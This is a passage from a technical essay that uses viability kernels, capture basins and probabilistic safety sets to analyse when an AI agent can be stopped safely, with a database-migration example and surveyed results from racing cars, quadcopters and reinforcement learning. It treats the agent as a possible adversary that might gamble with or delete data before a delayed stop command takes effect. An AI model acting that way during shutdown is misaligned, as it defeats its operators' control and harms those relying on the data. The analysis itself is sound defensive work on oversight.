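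The general rule below is a derivation from the definitions, not a published theorem. Let D be the set that the chosen kind of stopping requires: the shelter, the capture basin or the kernel, computed for whoever takes over. Let A be the set of actions the agent can take while the command is on its way. Then define

D(0) = D

D(m+1) = the states x in K such that f(x, a) is in D(m) for every a in A.

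D(m) is the set of states from which a stop command that takes m steps to work is harmless, whatever the agent does in the meantime. If the state is in D(m), every action leads to a state in D(m − 1), and after m steps the successor takes over in D. If the state is in K but outside D(m), some action leads out of D(m − 1), and the agent can keep choosing such actions until the system leaves K or the successor takes over outside D. If there are other disturbances, f(x, a, v) must be in D(m) for every a and every v. The earlier case, in which nobody acts during the handover, is the one where A contains only u0.

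If doing nothing is one of the agent's options, D(m+1) always lies inside D(m). Every state in the set computed for the longest possible delay is then also in the set for any shorter delay.

Operators can also use the sets to decide when to issue the command. While the state is in D(m+1), it will still be in D(m) after one more step, whatever the agent does. If the state is in D(m) but not in D(m+1), this may be the last moment when a stop is certain to be harmless. If the state starts in D(m) and operators issue the command at the first such moment, it will always come in time.

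For the database, suppose the command takes one step, the agent can choose any control in the table, and D is the viability kernel {O, M, N, H}. At M the agent can start the gamble before the command takes effect, and at H it can stop relaying, so D(1) is only {O, N}. D(2) is {N}, because from O the agent can start the migration and then gamble. Under the rule, the operators must issue the stop while the agent is still at O, so the agent can never finish the migration itself. At most it starts the migration before the command takes effect, and the successor then takes over at M, where it can still save the data by rolling back or finishing.

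A safety filter solves this problem if it acts without delay and the agent can't disable it. Suppose the filter enforces the capture basin {O, M, N}, so that at M it allows only rolling back and finishing. Every action it allows then leads to a state in the basin. D(m) contains {O, M, N} however large m is, so the operators don't have to act quickly. Other limits on the agent matter more when the stop command is slow.

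If the command might never take effect and there are finitely many states, the only safe states are those from which the agent can never reach a state outside D. Without the filter, N is the only such state in the database example.

### How strong an adversary to assume

The guarantee covers only the disturbances in V, which the designer has to choose. Suppose the designer assumes that the brakes can lose at most 1 and lets the car travel at 20 metres per second when it is 50 metres from the wall. If the brakes lose 2, the car hits the wall at 10 metres per second.

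The obvious precaution is to make V larger. A larger V can only shrink the kernel, because a set that the controller can keep against more disturbances is also one it can keep against fewer. For the car, the cost rises faster and faster:

| Braking the car may lose | Distance needed at 20 metres per second |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 40 m |
| 1 m/s² | 50 m |
| 2 m/s² | 66.7 m |
| 3 m/s² | 100 m |
| 4 m/s² | 200 m |
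| 5 m/s² | no distance is enough |

In the last row, only stationary cars are safe. If V also included a push towards the wall stronger than the brakes, even stationary cars would be unsafe, and the kernel would be empty. An empty kernel gives the operator no guidance, because a parked car and a speeding one count as equally unsafe.

The same thing happens if we assume that an agent can do anything during the delay. An agent with full access to a company's servers can cause harm with a single command from nearly every state, so D(1) is nearly empty. But operators can change what the agent is able to do, which isn't true of the weather or of worn brakes. If they remove its permission to delete databases, they make A smaller and D(1) larger. Removing permissions is a better way to shrink A than assuming that the agent won't use them, because that assumption is only as good as the prediction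 of the agent's behaviour, and people who want to stop an agent often doubt that prediction.

Sometimes the adversary is just a computational device. *A Modified Riccati Transformation* treats one part of a system as a worst-case disturbance to another, which gives a smaller set than the true kernel but allows the parts to be handled separately. Liniger and Lygeros similarly treat the rounding errors of their grid as a worst-case disturbance.

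### People who disagree about how the world works

The disturbance v can also represent disagreement about how a system behaves. If several people have different models of the system, let v be the choice of model. A state is then safe if some policy keeps the system in K whichever model is right. The study of shared environmental resources mentioned earlier calls the set of these states the *guaranteed viability kernel*. Its example is a lake that may become choked with algae as nutrients accumulate. The people who use the lake decide which states are acceptable, and the kernel contains those from which they can keep it acceptable without first settling which of their conflicting models is correct.

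People who don't know which model is correct should use the leadership kernel, because they have to commit to an action before they find out. Computing a kernel for each model and keeping the states they have in common isn't enough. Suppose one engineer is certain that the old database will be unreachable during the migration, and another is certain that the new one will be. Both say that M is safe, the first because the agent can finish and the second because it can roll back. But no single action at M is safe under both models, so they should not let the agent start the migration until they know who is right.

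Some disagreements are simpler. If one person thinks the agent could accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared during the delay and another thinks 3, they can plan for 3, since that covers both.

The worst-case approach is somewhat too strict for disagreements, because it allows the adversary to switch models at every step, and nobody in the argument believes the lake changes models from step to step. If a single model is right throughout, people may learn which one from how the system responds. States outside the leadership kernel may then be safe for a controller that uses past observations.

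Adding a model can shrink the kernel but never enlarge it, so anyone who proposes a sufficiently pessimistic model can empty the kernel and veto every plan. The group then has to decide which models to include. The method provides no basis for this decision, because it gives a model that one person barely believes the same weight as one that everybody accepts.

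## Random outcomes and hidden states: when safety forever cannot be certain

A worst-case guarantee makes no distinction between a failure with a one-in-a-million chance and one that happens half the time. If a rare failure is always possible, the discriminating and leadership kernels may both be empty, even when people would accept the risk. People who can estimate the odds can accept less than certainty. Instead of the rule f, they need the probabilities Pr(y | x, u), the chance that the next state is y after using control u at state x.

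### Safe with probability one

The *almost-sure kernel* is the largest set D in K such that

for every x in D, there is a control u for which the next state is in D with probability one.

Elimination also finds this kernel. Each round keeps the states from which some control is certain to lead into the previous round's set. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) proves that the rounds converge to exactly the states from which some policy keeps the system in K forever with probability one. The result holds under conditions much like those for the ordinary kernel, and finite systems always meet them.

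With finitely many states, the almost-sure kernel is the leadership kernel with chance as the adversary, because a control has to work for every outcome with nonzero probability. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, make the same point for finite horizons, where full confidence requires safety in every scenario if each has nonzero probability.

Chance and an adversary do differ when the system has to reach a particular state. Suppose each attempt to roll back at M fails half the time, leaving the queue intact. An adversary could prevent wind-down by making every attempt fail. If failures are random, ten attempts in a row fail about 0.1% of the time, and the probability that none ever succeeds is zero. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) draws this distinction (a POMDP is a random system whose controller can't see the state directly).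 Success within a deadline of T attempts is still not certain, but has probability 1 − 2^(−T).

### Safe for T steps with high probability

The *probabilistic kernel* for T steps and risk δ is the set of states from which some policy keeps the system in K for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. Doyen and De Lara compute it by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. Let W(n, x) be the best achievable probability of staying in K for n more steps from x. For states outside K it is zero, and for states in K

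W(0, x) = 1

W(n+1, x) = max over u of (sum over y of Pr(y | x, u) W(n, y)).

The kernel contains the states with W(T, x) ≥ 1 − δ. The recursion works because staying in K for n+1 steps means being in K now and then staying there for n steps from wherever the system lands. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and control, so the best plan from a state y is the same however the system got there.

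Taking the minimum over policies instead of the maximum gives the probability of safety under the worst policy. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) defines both versions. The minimum suits the interval before a stop command takes effect, while the agent still chooses the actions.

Doyen and De Lara illustrate the recursion with a whole number that changes by x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t). The control u is −1 or +1, and K is {−1, 0, 1}. The shock w is −1 or +1 with a probability of 1% each, and otherwise 0. From −1 or 1, the controller can step towards 0, and no shock can push the number out of K. From 0, the controller has to step to one side, and a shock in the same direction pushes the number out.

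They put the best chance of surviving 40 steps from 0 at about 67%. However, their calculation leaves the number at 0 after a step without a shock, while their rule moves it to −1 or 1, where the next step is safe. With this corrected, the recursion gives about 82%, because the 1% risk arises roughly every other step and adds up to about 18% over the 40 steps.

### Why relaying at H fails in the long run

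Suppose relaying at H fails independently with probability 0.001 at each step, and any failure loses the data. Then W(n, H) = 0.999^n.

| Steps of relaying | Chance that the data survive |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

The data's chance of surviving tends to zero as the number of steps grows, so more careful operators can delay the loss but not prevent it. If relaying failed once in a million steps, the data would have the same 37% chance of surviving a million steps.

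At O and N nobody has to do anything, so no procedure can fail, and W is 1 for every n. The almost-sure kernel is therefore {O, M, N}, which no longer includes H and is the same as the capture basin of the shelter.

Closing down may be risky too. Suppose rolling back and finishing each have a 1% chance of losing the data, ten times the risk of relaying for one step. M is then no longer in the almost-sure kernel, but the data still have a 99% chance of surviving forever, because the operators take the risk only once. H is slightly safer than M over the first ten steps and more dangerous over any longer period.

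Tkachev and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If, from every state in a set, even the best policy has at least a fixed chance ε > 0 of leaving the set within m steps, then the chance of staying for km steps is at most (1 − ε)^k, so the chance of staying forever is zero. Gao, Johansson and Xie add in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (2019) that a system can stay in a set forever with positive probability only if the set contains a smaller set where the system can stay forever with certainty.

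With finitely many states, the best chance of staying in K forever equals the best chance of reaching the almost-sure kernel without leaving K first. Each state outside the almost-sure kernel is removed in some round n of the elimination, and from that state the system has a positive chance of leaving K within n steps, whatever anyone does. The system can't avoid leaving K indefinitely while it faces that risk, so it must eventually either reach the almost-sure kernel or leave K.

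Two examples from Gao and colleagues show why a refuge matters. In the first, a robot on a four-by-four grid moves straight ahead in only 80% of its attempts and otherwise drifts to one side. From some positions it can still avoid the obstacles forever with probability at least 90%, because the grid has a cell where it can stay for good. In the second, a controller keeps a room between 23 and 28 °C for 50 minutes with probability at least 98%. The room has no refuge, because its disturbances follow a normal distribution and one large enough to push the temperature out of range is possible at every step. The temperature is therefore certain to leave the range eventually.

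A risk that shrinks fast enough is an exception. If the operators at H improved so that their chance of failure fell by 1% at every step, the risks would add up to only 0.1, and the data would survive forever with a probability of about 90%. A risk that fell in proportion to 1/t would shrink too slowly, since its sum grows without limit. Gao and colleagues state their result without limiting the number of states. The improving operators appear to be a counterexample to that version, since each level of skill is a new state.

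Takeover at H therefore gives a weaker guarantee than wind-down at M. Relaying forever is not enough at H, because the operators would also have to keep getting better at it. In practice disks fail, so the shelter isn't perfectly safe either. No state is then safe forever, and one has to compare failure rates. An idle database that fails once in ten million steps has a 99.99% chance of surviving a thousand steps, compared with 37% for relaying.

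Small errors in a model can also greatly change the calculated chance of staying safe forever. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) warns that a limit on the error in one step does not generally carry over to an infinite horizon. A model in which relaying never fails is wrong by only 0.001 per step, but it gives the chance of staying safe forever as one when it is actually zero.

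### A risk budget for each step or for the whole task

Someone who accepts some risk has to decide whether to limit it per step or per task. If each step may carry a risk of ε, the risk over T steps can reach

1 − (1 − ε)^T,

which is slightly less than Tε when this is small. An agent with a budget of 0.1% per step can therefore have a 63% chance of causing harm during a task of 1,000 steps.

A 1% limit on the risk of the whole task is less restrictive than a limit of 0.001% on each of its 1,000 steps. If every other step is harmless, the whole-task limit allows a single rollback with a risk of 0.5%, but the per-step limit rules that rollback out. As long as the risks of the steps add up to no more than 1%, the chance of any harm is at most 1%, even if the failures are related.

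The drawback is that somebody has to track how much of the budget is left. The remaining budget can be part of the state, like the running total of costs described earlier.

A filter that renews its risk budget at every step can approve a plan that is certain to fail eventually. H passes the test "at least 95% safe for the next 51 steps", since 0.999^51 is just over 0.95. After 51 steps of relaying it passes again, and it keeps passing until the data are lost. To prevent this, the filter has to count the horizon down to the end of the task and subtract the risk already taken from the budget.

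Even a risk budget for each task may cover too little. If a company runs 100 tasks a day with a 1% risk of harm each, it has only a 37% chance of getting through a day without harm. The budget should cover all the activity that somebody is answerable for.

Many methods for training agents limit the expected number of violations per task instead. A limit of 0.01 keeps the chance of any violation at or below 1%. But a limit of 5 would permit a violation in every task, which is too weak if one violation deletes the database.

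### When the controller can't see the state

So far the controller has always known the state. Suppose instead that the operators' dashboard shows only "migration in progress, data intact", which is true at both M and P. M is in the kernel but P is not, so the operators can't tell whether a safe way to stop still exists.

A controller in this position can keep track of its *belief support*, the set B of states consistent with its past controls and observations. After it applies control u and observes o, the new support contains every state that can follow a state in B under u and would produce o. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that this update requires knowing only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. Determining whether the controller can stay safe with probability one from a given support also requires only this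 knowledge.

The kernel is now a collection of supports instead of a set of states. It is the largest collection in which every support lies inside K and

for every support B in the collection, there is a control u such that, whatever the controller observes next, the new support is also in the collection.

The same control has to work for every state in B. Suppose a crash at M has corrupted one of the two databases. In state M1 the new database is corrupted, so only rolling back saves the data. In state M2 the old one is corrupted, so only finishing saves it. Both states are in the ordinary kernel, but an operator who doesn't know which state the system is in may lose the data whatever they choose, as with the unreachable database earlier. The collection therefore contains {M1} and {M2} but not {M1, M2}.

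*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* proves that every subset of a safe support is also safe, so learning more about the state never makes a safe situation unsafe. But combining two safe supports can produce an unsafe one, which can make the new kernel much smaller than the ordinary kernel. In a system with 1,000 states, where each state has exactly one safe control and no two states share it, all 1,000 states are in the ordinary kernel. Yet a controller that has narrowed the possibilities to two states still has no control that is safe in both.

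The number of supports also grows exponentially with the number of states. Six states have 63 non-empty supports, and 40 states have about a trillion. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes this growth and uses partial models in response. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) saves some work by storing only the safe supports it has found and checking each action when the planner considers it, rather than listing permitted actions in advance.

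Gathering information can enlarge the kernel. If the queue at M can last one more step, the operators can use that step to compare the two databases. The support {M1, M2} is then safe, because the comparison reduces it to either {M1} or {M2}. No check can make {M, P} safe, because the data cannot be saved if P is the real state. The operators have to prevent that support from arising, for example by blocking the bulk conversion.

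The odds matter again once people accept less than certainty. If P has a probability of 1%, finishing has a 99% chance of saving the data. If P and M are equally likely, the chance is only 50%.

Stopping an agent can make the state harder to determine. For example, the agent may know which database is corrupted, while its successor can see only the dashboard. The kernel for takeover should therefore reflect what the successor can observe. If the agent keeps an accurate log as it works, the log can narrow the set of states that the successor has to consider possible.

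Hidden states affect withdrawal less than the other kinds of stopping, because nobody has to choose an action afterwards. Withdrawal is harmless whenever every state in the support is in the shelter. An operator who can't tell O from N can still switch the agent off safely. Wind-down and takeover can be unsafe even when every possible state is in the capture basin or the kernel, as M1 and M2 show.

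### Learning to keep safe options open

An agent that learns by trial and error usually knows neither the kernel nor the odds of each outcome. One approach is to reward it for varying its actions, as mentioned earlier. Massiani and colleagues measure this variety by *entropy*, which equals ln k when a policy chooses among k actions with equal probability. A safe policy can use only viable actions, so its entropy is low in states with few of them, and the reward steers the agent away from those states. The weight α on the entropy reward is called the temperature.

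Massiani and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that failed if it tilted to 90 degrees. The reward encouraged leaning at 40 degrees, further than the motor could hold. They trained 25 agents at each temperature without noise, then ran each agent for 100 episodes, taking its most likely action plus a random error. The table gives the average share of episodes without a failure. It lists the largest possible error as a share of the strongest action.

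| Temperature α | Errors up to 50% | Errors up to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% |

Agents trained at higher temperatures stayed more upright, so they earned less reward but had more room for error. The results for a simulated one-legged hopping robot were less regular. With errors up to 50%, its success rate rose from 31% at α = 0.1 to 95% at 0.9, then fell to 83% at 1.0. The results also varied widely between training runs, and some agents trained at high temperatures learned to stand still.

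An agent trained this way gives every action some probability, including unsafe ones. Taking the gamble at M on one visit in a thousand would create the same long-run problem as relaying at H. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty for failure makes the most likely action safe at every state in the kernel, so operators can deploy a policy that always takes that action. The penalty has to grow with the temperature, because otherwise the reward for entropy outweighs it.

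The number of viable actions is a poor guide to safe stopping, though. M has three, O has two, and N and H have one each. An agent rewarded only for entropy would stay near the half-finished migration and would rate a finished one and endless relaying equally. Having several safe actions protects a robot whose motors constantly make errors. It matters much less at N, where the one safe action is to do nothing.

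Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use the probabilistic kernel to reduce failures during training itself. They chose a finite horizon because their systems have unbounded noise, which rules out promises about forever. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, repeats three steps:

1. It learns a model of the system from the data so far, and estimates where the model is unreliable.
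2. It trains a safety filter inside the model to avoid both failures and unreliable regions.
3. It trains the agent with the filter in place, and uses the new data to improve the model.

As the model improves, the reliable region grows and the filter can permit more. The researchers tested the method on a cart that had to balance a pole while driving to the edge of its permitted range, and on a two-legged walker whose state has 17 dimensions. Over ten runs of each task, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of three other methods, and it failed at most once per run on the cart. It scored better than the two other safety methods on the cart and about as well as the better of them on the walker. A method with no safety mechanism scored higher on both tasks.

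The failure count began only after every method had received initial data or an equal amount of practice, so it excludes failures during first contact with an unknown system. The filter's protection also depends on the model being accurate wherever it appears reliable. On the walker, the agent's performance stopped improving early, and Eisele and colleagues list exploration in high-dimensional systems as a limitation.

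*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) trains a single policy without a separate filter. The policy is trained on a value that combines task and safety, in which the safety of its future behaviour caps the reward it can expect. In simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances, the trained agents had almost no violations. When outcomes are random, however, the safety equation averages over the possible next states. An action with a 99% chance of leading to a safety value of 1 and a 1% chance of leading to −1 averages 0.98 and counts as safe, although the state may be outside the almost-sure kernel.

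## Computing the kernel, and what happens when the computed set is wrong

The database example has only six states in K, so three rounds of elimination were enough to find its kernel. A car's distance and speed can take infinitely many values, so a computer can't check them one by one. Practical methods therefore approximate the kernel, and anyone who relies on the result needs to know whether it may wrongly include states or wrongly leave them out.

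### From the elimination to a grid

The French mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre devised the standard method, which Kittel and colleagues use for their model of the climate and the economy. It has four steps:

1. Divide time into short steps.
2. Lay a grid over K and treat the grid points as the only states.
3. Enlarge the dynamics. The system almost never moves from one grid point exactly onto another, so let it move to any grid point within a distance r of where it would really land.
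4. Delete every grid point from which no control leads to a remaining grid point, and repeat until nothing changes.

Without the third step, most grid points would have no successor on the grid, and the procedure would delete nearly all of them. The procedure always ends if K is bounded, because there are finitely many points to delete.

The enlargement can also keep states from which a crash is unavoidable. In the car example, suppose maximum braking is 5 m/s², the time step is 0.1 s, and the grid spacing is 1 m in position and 1 m/s in speed. The car may move to any grid point within half a spacing of its actual next state. A car that reaches the wall at 4 m/s is 0.4 m past it one step later, but the nearest grid position is still the wall. On the grid, the car brakes to a standstill without passing the wall, so the algorithm counts the state as safe.

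| Time step | Grid spacing (m and m/s) | Highest speed at the wall that counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1 | 5 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 0.1 | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 0.01 | 0.05 m/s |
| 0.01 s | 1 | 50 m/s |

A finer grid reduces the error, but a shorter time step increases it, because the car moves less in each step and rounding cancels a larger share of the movement. The grid spacing therefore has to shrink faster than the time step. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) cites an error bound of the same form, spacing divided by time step, for a related family of methods.

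The enlargement only gives the system extra moves, which can never shrink a kernel. As the grid becomes finer, r goes to zero and the extra moves disappear. Under continuity conditions like those for the limit of the sets K(n), the computed sets then converge to the true kernel.

Whether a grid can also lose safe states depends on the size of the enlargement. Suppose two states a distance r apart are at most Lr apart one step later if they use the same control. Take a state in the true kernel and a grid point within r of it. If both use the same control, the grid point moves to within Lr of the true next state, which is itself within r of some grid point. An enlargement of (L + 1)r, with K widened by r, is therefore enough to keep every grid point within r of the kernel. With a smaller enlargement, the algorithm may round a safe state to an unsafe neighbour and then delete it. This probably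 explains why Liniger and Lygeros describe the usual result as an outer approximation, while Tabbara and colleagues warn that it may neither contain the true kernel nor lie inside it.

Kittel and colleagues had to solve two further problems. The economy in their model could grow without limit, but the grid has to be finite, so they replaced each variable x with x/(m + x), which always lies between 0 and 1. They chose m near the values they cared about most. For a queue with m = 1,000, a length of 1,000 becomes 0.5 and a length of 99,000 becomes 0.99. Their model also moved thousands of times faster in some states than in others, so no single time step suited all of them. They rescaled time to even out the speeds, which leaves the kernel and the capture basin unchanged because neither depends on how long anything takes. The set of states that are stoppable within T steps does depend on how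 long things take, so anyone who needs a deadline has to keep track of the original time.

### What each direction of error means for a stop

An *outer approximation* contains the true kernel, and an *inner approximation* lies inside it. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues point out that the elimination produces outer approximations, because each K(n) contains the kernel, and that any viability domain is an inner approximation.

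If we stop the elimination for the database after one round, the doomed state P is still in the set. An operator who trusts this set will let the agent start the bulk conversion, expecting to be able to stop it safely. An outer approximation thus includes states from which nobody can stop the agent safely, and the mistake may go unnoticed until somebody tries. With the inner approximation {O, M}, the agent can be stopped safely from every state in the set, but it may never finish the migration because an inner approximation also rules out harmless work.

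If one computes the dangerous states instead of the safe ones, it is safe to include too many states but not too few. Wetzlinger and Althoff therefore use an outer approximation for the states from which a system cannot avoid an obstacle, and an inner one for the states from which it can reach a goal. Whether a published outer approximation is safe to rely on depends on which set it approximates.

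If a computed set lies inside the kernel, somebody could take over safely from any state in it. A safety filter also needs the set to be controlled-invariant, so that every state in it has an action that keeps the system in the set. For example, {M} lies inside the kernel, but every action available at M leaves {M}, so a filter that enforced {M} would have no action to permit.

### Why grids soon become too large

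A grid with 100 points for each variable has 100^n points if the state has n variables.

| Variables | Grid points | Storage at one byte per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 10 kilobytes |
| 3 | 1 million | 1 megabyte |
| 4 | 100 million | 100 megabytes |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 1 terabyte |
| 12 | 10^24 | 1 trillion terabytes |

Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by 2^n for n variables, or 4,096 for twelve. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin, 2014) puts the practical limit of grid methods at fewer than five variables. Computers have improved since then, but a thousand times more memory allows only one or two more variables at this resolution.

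Software has the same problem even without continuous variables. A hundred yes-or-no facts about an agent's surroundings, such as whether a given file exists or a given message has been sent, allow about 10^30 states. The database example has few states only because it leaves out nearly everything about the agent's surroundings.

### Racing miniature cars with a computed kernel

Liniger and Lygeros computed kernels for physical 1:43 scale cars on a track 37 centimetres wide. A full model of the car has six state variables, too many for their grid. They planned instead with a simplified model, in which the car drives at a constant velocity for 0.16 seconds and then switches to another from a list of 129. The simplified model's state is the car's two position coordinates, its heading and its current velocity. Each plan covers three of these constant-velocity segments.

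A real car is almost never exactly on a grid point, and the usual algorithm guarantees nothing about a car a centimetre away from one, even if its list of safe grid points is correct. Liniger and Lygeros therefore allowed for the worst case of the car's unknown position within its cell. A car within r of a grid point lands within Lr of where a car starting on that point would land, so they added a disturbance of up to Lr to every move and computed the discriminating kernel, in which the controller sees the disturbance before acting. This order is justified because the controller measures the car's position and so knows how far it is from the grid point.

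From any state in the cell around a point of this kernel, some control provably brings the simplified car into the cells of other points in the kernel. The proof required changing the standard discriminating-kernel algorithm because it checks only a finite list of disturbances. A disturbance between two on the list could push the car into a cell that the algorithm never examined.

The two kernels were compared in a simulation of 200 seconds, or about 23 laps, divided into 10,000 steps of 0.02 seconds. Each step in which the car was outside the permitted track counts as a violation. The coarse grid had about 66 million points, 4 centimetres apart, and the fine grid about 157 million, 3 centimetres apart.

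| Planner | Mean lap | Violations | Typical planning time per step | Time to compute the kernel beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No kernel | 8.77 s | 10 | 43.7 ms | none |
| Viability kernel, coarse grid | 8.57 s | 0 | 0.90 ms | 5 hours |
| Viability kernel, fine grid | 8.39 s | 3 | 0.87 ms | 12 hours |
| Discriminating kernel, coarse grid | 8.60 s | 1 | 0.87 ms | 44 hours |
| Discriminating kernel, fine grid | 8.41 s | 6 | 1.03 ms | 110 hours |

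The cars drove faster with a kernel than without one, because the planner could discard trajectories that were bound to fail early and spend its time on good ones. Without a kernel, planning took up to 334 milliseconds, but the controller had only 20 milliseconds available. Using a kernel required computing it beforehand and storing up to 4.4 gigabytes of lookup tables.

On the real track, Liniger and Lygeros ran only the coarse-grid planners, again for 200 seconds each. They set the planners to stay 1.5 centimetres from the edge and counted a violation whenever the car came within half a centimetre of it.

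| Kernel | Median lap | Violations | Typical planning time | Longest planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viability | 8.86 s | 42 | 1.13 ms | 12.9 ms |
| Discriminating | 8.94 s | 46 | 1.18 ms | 11.1 ms |

Violations were slightly more frequent with the discriminating kernel in all three comparisons, although the differences are too small to mean much. These results don't support Liniger and Lygeros's conclusion that the discriminating kernel produces a safer driving style, which they base on the car braking earlier before curves. The adversary protected the car against rounding, but most of the violations on the track came from the difference between the real car and the model, which neither kernel covers.

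Caution about rounding also had a drawback. When the researchers placed obstacles in difficult positions on the simulated track, the discriminating kernel was empty for one of two layouts, while the planner with the ordinary kernel drove around the obstacles. The kernel was empty partly because the simplified model of the car cannot stop, although the real car can. The control program used an emergency stop whenever the car was outside the kernel and no neighbouring cell was viable. An empty computed kernel may therefore mean only that the model leaves out the safest action.

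### Linear systems: moving whole shapes

In a *linear* system, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control, so averaging two starting states and their plans also averages the resulting paths. If K and the set of controls are convex, and one plan keeps the system safe from state A and another from state B, then the average of the two plans keeps it safe from the midpoint. The kernel is therefore convex too, and a computer can represent it as a single shape instead of a list of points. A box in 100 dimensions, for example, takes only 200 numbers to describe.

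Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin build such a shape from a state they know to be safe. They pick a random direction, follow it to the edge of K, and find the furthest safe state along that line by repeatedly halving the interval and testing the middle. They test a state by looking for a sequence of controls that keeps the system safe for a set time. The safe states they find become the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and by convexity every state inside it is safe. They also compute an outer approximation, which shows how much of the safe set the polytope might miss.

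If a controller measures the state only at intervals, the system might leave the constraint set K and return between two measurements. This cannot happen if the state is at least Mδ inside K at each measurement, where M is the system's greatest possible speed and δ is the interval. For a car that never exceeds 20 metres per second and takes a measurement every tenth of a second, this margin is 2 metres.

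Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems*, use ellipsoids instead and allow for disturbances. They divide the time horizon into short intervals and work backwards, keeping at each stage the states from which the controller can reach the next ellipsoid whatever the disturbance. The amount of computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables. Both groups tested their methods on a four-rotor aircraft with twelve state variables, far too many for a grid-based method. The guarantees cover a finite time, though the ellipsoid method's guarantee extends to infinite time under an additional condition.

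Wetzlinger and Althoff handle still larger systems, with well over a hundred variables. They move sets forwards and backwards in time using shapes for which the necessary operations require little computation. One example is the *zonotope*, the shape produced by sliding a point along a line segment, then sliding the result along another segment, and so on. They compute both inner and outer approximations, so a user can choose the one that errs on the safe side for the purpose.

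All three methods require linearity, which few software agents have. At M, either rolling back or finishing saves the data, but doing half of each would probably lose it.

### Certifying whole cells

Tabbara and colleagues keep the grid but make claims about whole cells instead of single points. Their method finds the states from which a system can reach a target without entering a failure set. If the target is the shelter and the failure set is everything outside K, these states form the capture basin that wind-down requires.

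For each cell and each control, the method finds every cell the system could land in from anywhere in the starting cell. It then calculates a lower value by assuming the system always lands in the worst of these cells, and an upper value by assuming it always lands in the best. If the lower value is positive, the system can reach the target safely from every state in the starting cell, and if the upper value is zero or negative, it can't from any of them. The method splits each undecided cell in two and repeats the calculation.

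The lower value gives an inner approximation at any grid size, because a coarser grid only leaves more cells undecided. It is stricter than the race-car method because it requires one action to work for every state in a cell, as the leadership kernel does. The upper value is reliable only if the system has a finite list of controls or the method also accounts for controls between those on its list.

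This method can also provide a deadline. The value of reaching the target shrinks by a factor γ with every step, so a high guaranteed value means an early arrival. If the greatest value at the target is 0.5, a cell's guaranteed value is 0.25, and γ is 0.96, the system arrives within

log(0.25/0.5) / log(0.96) ≈ 16.98,

so in at most 16 steps. This is exactly what "stoppable within T steps" requires.

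Tabbara and colleagues ran the method on a laptop with 18 gigabytes of memory.

| System | Variables | Share of the state space decided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 97.7% | 5 minutes |
| Aircraft evading a pursuer | 3 | 88.0% | 22 minutes |
| Point moving in a plane, controlled by acceleration | 4 | 94.3% | 32 minutes |
| Simplified bicycle | 5 | 11.5% | 1 minute |

The last row gives the result after eight rounds of splitting. The computer ran out of memory in the ninth. The method avoids the ordinary grid's error of marking unsafe states as safe, but its memory use still grows with dimension, as the grid's does.

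For a *Dubins car*, which drives at a constant speed and can only steer, the researchers simulated one random starting state in each of the 983,988 cells that the method had certified. Every car reached the target safely and on time. The guarantee still depends on a correct model and a known limit on how quickly nearby states can separate. The researchers ignored small errors in the numerical integration, which existing software can bound.

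### Neural networks and local repair

The safety value function measures how close the system ever comes to harm under the best controls. A neural network can approximate it without storing a grid, by learning from sampled states and estimating the value everywhere else. These estimates usually come with no guarantee of accuracy, and a small error near the edge of the safe set is enough to let the system leave the set.

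*Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues, 2023) presents HJ-Patch, an algorithm that repairs the network's errors near the edge of the set, since safety depends on the edge by Nagumo's theorem. HJ-Patch first recalculates the values of the grid points near the edge. Wherever a value falls, it adds the neighbouring points that are near the new edge to the points it recalculates. It stops when no value near the edge changes.

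Tonkens and colleagues prove that if the algorithm converges, it finds the viability kernel of the set the network proposed. It can therefore remove states from which failure is unavoidable, but can't add safe states that the network missed. The proof holds only on the grid, and carries over to the real system only if the grid is fine enough. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) restates the guarantee with a stricter condition that leaves a buffer for errors between grid points.

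The tests used the repaired functions in safety filters for simulated quadcopters, with 1,000 flights in the four-variable case. Each flight used either a learned controller or a standard feedback controller. The table gives the share of flights that became unsafe.

| Quadcopter and controller | Original network | After local repair | Full grid calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 variables, learned | 66.1% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
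| 4 variables, standard | 52.7% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| 6 variables, learned | 2.3% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| 6 variables, standard | 57.3% | 0.7% | 16.2% |

The repair needed more than ten times fewer calculations than the full grid with four variables, and a hundred times fewer with six. Some failures remained because both grids were too coarse for the guarantee to apply. The six-variable network looked fairly safe when tested with the learned controller, but more than half the flights failed with a different controller behind the same filter. A network that has only supervised one agent may fail in the same way when somebody replaces that agent.

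### Learning the kernel from recorded data

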